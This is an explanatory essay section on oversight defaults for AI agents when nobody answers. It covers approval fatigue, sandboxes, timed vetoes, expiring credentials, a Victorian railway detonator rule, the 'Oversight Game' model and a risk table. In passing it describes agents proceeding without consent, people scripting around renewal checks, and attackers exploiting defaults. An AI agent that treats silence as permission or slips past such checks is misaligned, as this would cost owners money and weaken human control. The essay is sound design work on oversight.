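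Approval fatigue is one argument against always stopping. If every unanswered question blocks the work, people will turn the questions off. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants in a usability study said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approvals may reflect pressure to deliver work rather than growing trust. A company that requires agents to stop when nobody answers could therefore end up with no checks, because its staff have switched them off.

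The best response is to ask fewer questions without changing what silence means. In a sandbox, a closed environment where an agent can do little damage, the agent can do much of its work without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that a sandbox cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. However, the sandbox must be configured correctly, and actions such as paying a supplier have to happen outside it. Another option is to limit what "Always Allow" permits. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* restricted each such grant to a boundary, such as email to one company's addresses, and participants granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts. The study had only 16 participants, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

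Lost work is the objection to stopping that users will feel most often. An agent that starts 200 payments at nine in the evening, doubts the third, and waits until eight the next morning has wasted the night. This is a decisive argument against ending the whole run, but a weak one against holding the doubtful payment. If the doubt concerns only that bill, the program can set it aside and let the agent pay the other 199. But every payment is doubtful if the agent suspects that it has last week's list.

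An attacker may also exploit a cautious default. If the agent stops whenever it is in doubt, anybody who can create doubt can stop it, perhaps by sending a stream of confusing invoices at the end of the month. Malicious passengers already delay trains in this way. The opposite default is more dangerous because it lets an attacker take the company's money, rather than just delay its payments. If the agent treats silence as consent, a fraudster only has to send his request when the manager is asleep, or bury it among a hundred others. For anything that moves money or reveals secrets, the company should accept the delays of a cautious default and limit how much work one sender can hold up.

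These arguments conflict less than they seem to. The good reasons for stopping concern the action the agent is unsure about, while most of the good reasons for carrying on concern the rest of its work. An agent that can pause one action and continue with the others satisfies both. This is difficult when the actions depend on one another, as in the database migration.

### Timed vetoes

A company can also set a deadline, after which the agent goes ahead unless someone has vetoed the action. This is the sixth of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation. For example, the agent might hold each payment for ten minutes before sending it.

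The veto's value depends on whether anybody sees the message in time. Suppose the manager catches 90% of the harmful changes she looks at. During the day she sees 95% of the agent's messages within ten minutes, so a = 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. In the evening she sees 40%, so a = 0.36. With the other figures unchanged, the veto prevents £55.50 of expected loss per change during the day and £6 in the evening, when it barely covers the £5 cost of asking. The company could therefore have the program release unanswered payments at the deadline only while a named person is on duty, and hold them at other times.

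The strongest objections to timed vetoes come from the debate on weapons. In *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey (2018) describes five levels of human control. At the third, a program selects a target and a person must approve the attack. At the fourth, the person has a limited time to veto it, and at the fifth, the program attacks without human involvement. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), rejects the fourth level because a short time to veto leaves no room for doubt or deliberation. The time limit would also reinforce automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's answer and not look for evidence against it.

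ICRAC also rejects the third level. In an experiment on supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, operators who only had to approve the computer's recommendations became significantly less accurate when those recommendations were wrong. The deadline is therefore only part of the problem, since removing it wouldn't stop people from approving carelessly. The objection to letting an agent proceed when nobody answers is overwhelming for weapons, because silence would lead to an attack that nobody can undo. It is much weaker for a payment that the program holds for a whole working day before sending.

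### The dead-man control

A train driver's dead-man control does the reverse. The driver has to keep a handle or pedal pressed, and the brakes come on if he lets go. The train runs until it is stopped, but only while the driver continuously shows that he is there. Brakes can follow the same principle. According to Perez, the British government could from 1889 order passenger trains to have "self-applying" brakes, which come on automatically if the train breaks in two.

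The equivalent for an agent is a credential that expires every half hour unless a person renews it. If the supervisor falls asleep or loses her connection, the agent loses access to the bank within half an hour, even if nobody notices a problem. This suits an agent that works quickly and can stop safely at any moment.

The control shows that a person is present, but not that she is paying attention. A collapsed driver's leg may hold a pedal down, so later designs also require the driver to respond to a signal from time to time. A supervisor who clicks "renew" every half hour will probably do it from habit, much as Anthropic's testers approved commands, and an impatient programmer may write a script to click it automatically. An expired credential can also cut the agent off in the middle of a transaction. It would be better to block new tasks when the half hour is up but leave the agent enough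 access to finish the current one.

### The detonator rule

A Victorian railway rule offers a more flexible answer. Before radio, the crew of a stalled train had no quick way to warn the driver of the next train, which might run into them. The guard walked back along the track with detonators, small explosive charges that went off when a wheel ran over them. Perez found the procedure in the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book. The guard had to go back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box first, and leave charges at a quarter of a mile, half a mile and three-quarters of a mile.

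A train driver who set off a detonator had to stop and then proceed cautiously. Under the rule book, he had to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. The guard might have been hurt or still walking back along the line, so a driver who took silence as permission could have hit the stalled train.

But silence meant danger only after a detonator had gone off. Until then, a driver with clear signals kept going, and the railway could hardly have run otherwise. A company could likewise let its agent work without consent until something raises a doubt, such as a duplicate invoice number or a classifier alert. The agent would then hold the affected work until somebody clears it. OpenAI's thirty-minute rule treats an unresolved alert the same way.

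The 1898 rules also gave detonators to engine drivers, guards, gatekeepers and others who were likely to be near an obstruction. Somebody with no authority over a train could therefore change what its driver had to do if no further signal came. A similar power would be useful for the accounts clerk, who wouldn't need authority to end the run or access to the server. If she reported that last week's bills were going out again, the agent would no longer treat silence as consent and would hold the payments until the finance manager answered.

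Under this rule, a false report holds up the work until somebody clears it, so the company needs a person on duty to do so and should record who made each report. The rule also won't stop an agent when nobody suspects a fault, such as when it pays a convincing fraudster without triggering any warning.

### *The Oversight Game*

The rules so far fix the defaults in advance. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) ask whether an agent and a person could instead learn when to involve each other. Their model extends the off-switch game from one decision to a long series. At each step, an existing agent that cannot be retrained proposes an action, and a layer around it chooses whether to carry out the action or ask the person. At the same time, without knowing that choice, the person chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it.

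| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The action goes ahead | The person can change the action or shut the agent down |

In Overman and Bayati's setup, the person has control only when the agent asks and the person is overseeing. If the agent asks and nobody answers, the action goes ahead. The person also can't halt an agent that acts without asking. They deliberately excluded such halts to isolate what would make an agent choose to defer.

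Their main theorem concerns an agent that switches from asking to acting at one point in the game. If the switch doesn't leave the agent worse off, it can't leave the person worse off either. The theorem needs two assumptions:

1. The game is a Markov potential game. This means there is a shared score, and whenever either player changes strategy, that player's own payoff changes by exactly as much as the score.
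2. The person gets no separate benefit from being asked more often.

The proof starts with the shared score, which doesn't fall if the agent does no worse by acting. The person's payoff changes by the same amount as that score, plus whatever the person gains or loses from hearing fewer questions. The second assumption rules out a loss from hearing fewer questions, so the person's payoff can't fall.

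The result is reassuring mainly because of the first assumption. The simplest way to satisfy it is to give both players identical rewards, but Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the conclusion then holds by definition. The guarantee would not cover an invoice agent rewarded only for clearing its queue. Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker version for players whose interests don't match exactly. If the two players' payoffs never differ by more than δ, an agent that gains more than 2δ by acting also leaves the person better off.

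They prove two further results for players with identical rewards. The first covers a reward that penalises unsafe actions and subtracts a small amount for asking and overseeing. If any combination of strategies is completely safe, then in the safe combination that needs the least oversight, neither player can reduce oversight alone without giving up safety. Somebody has to specify which actions are unsafe, which is much of what a company finds difficult.

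The other result sets an upper limit on how much useful work the agent loses to corrections. If each correction lowers performance by at most ε, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is a number below 1 that gives less weight to later outcomes. At γ = 0.99, the limit is 100ε. The result covers a shutdown only if shutting down is nearly as good as continuing.

The main experiments all used identical rewards. In one, an agent had learned an efficient route across a grid before the researchers put lava in its way. The simulated person knew nothing about the destination and could only replace the agent's move with a random one that avoided the lava. After training, the pair reached the goal without touching lava, and the agent asked and the person intervened in about 28% of steps.

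A more realistic test used 144 tasks in which a user had left out something important, such as which guests should get access to a smart lock. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky moments and 3.9% of safe ones. Its overseer stepped in at 99.8% of risky moments and 2.7% of safe ones. Untrained agents are much worse at choosing when to ask. However, the overseer was another language model, which learned alongside the agent and was always available. Overman and Bayati say it is still important to test the approach with real people.

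In the game, an action goes ahead if nobody answers the agent's question, so a real manager who answered only 60% of the questions would let through 40% of the risky actions the agent asked about. For payments and deletions, a company should change this rule so that the agent waits until someone answers. The theorems wouldn't automatically apply to the altered game, because delays would give the agent a stronger reason not to ask. Its rewards would have to account for those delays.

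### Matching the default to the action

A company has to sort its agent's actions before it can choose sensible defaults for when nobody answers. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a filter that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The filter sorts actions by whether somebody can undo them and how much damage they could do. Very broad categories lead it to block a lot of safe work, but very fine ones take too much effort to maintain.

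To decide what an agent should do when nobody answers, a company needs to know not only those two measures but also how quickly the harm would arrive and whether stopping would itself cause harm. The table applies the arguments above to some typical tasks. The last row follows the detonator rule and overrides the others.

| Task | Can someone undo it? | How fast is the harm? | Is stopping dangerous? | Ordinary default | If nobody answers |
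|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a report | Yes | Slow | No | Act until stopped | Carry on and record the assumption |
| Editing many customer records | Yes, from a backup | Fast | Slightly | Act in small batches, with a program that can halt the work | Finish the batch and pause |
| Paying a bill that is due next week | Not once the money has gone | Slow, because the program can delay payment | Not before the due date | Timed veto while a named person is on duty | Release at the deadline only if that person is on duty, otherwise hold and ask someone else |
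| Changing a supplier's bank details | Not once the money has gone | Fast | No | Ask first | Hold the change and payments to that supplier, and carry on with other work |
| Moving a database while the shop is closed | Partly | Fast | Yes, until the shop reopens | Ask before starting | Continue only to the nearest safe state |
| Any task after a credible warning | Uncertain | Uncertain | Depends on the task | Ask before continuing | Stop the affected work at the nearest safe state |
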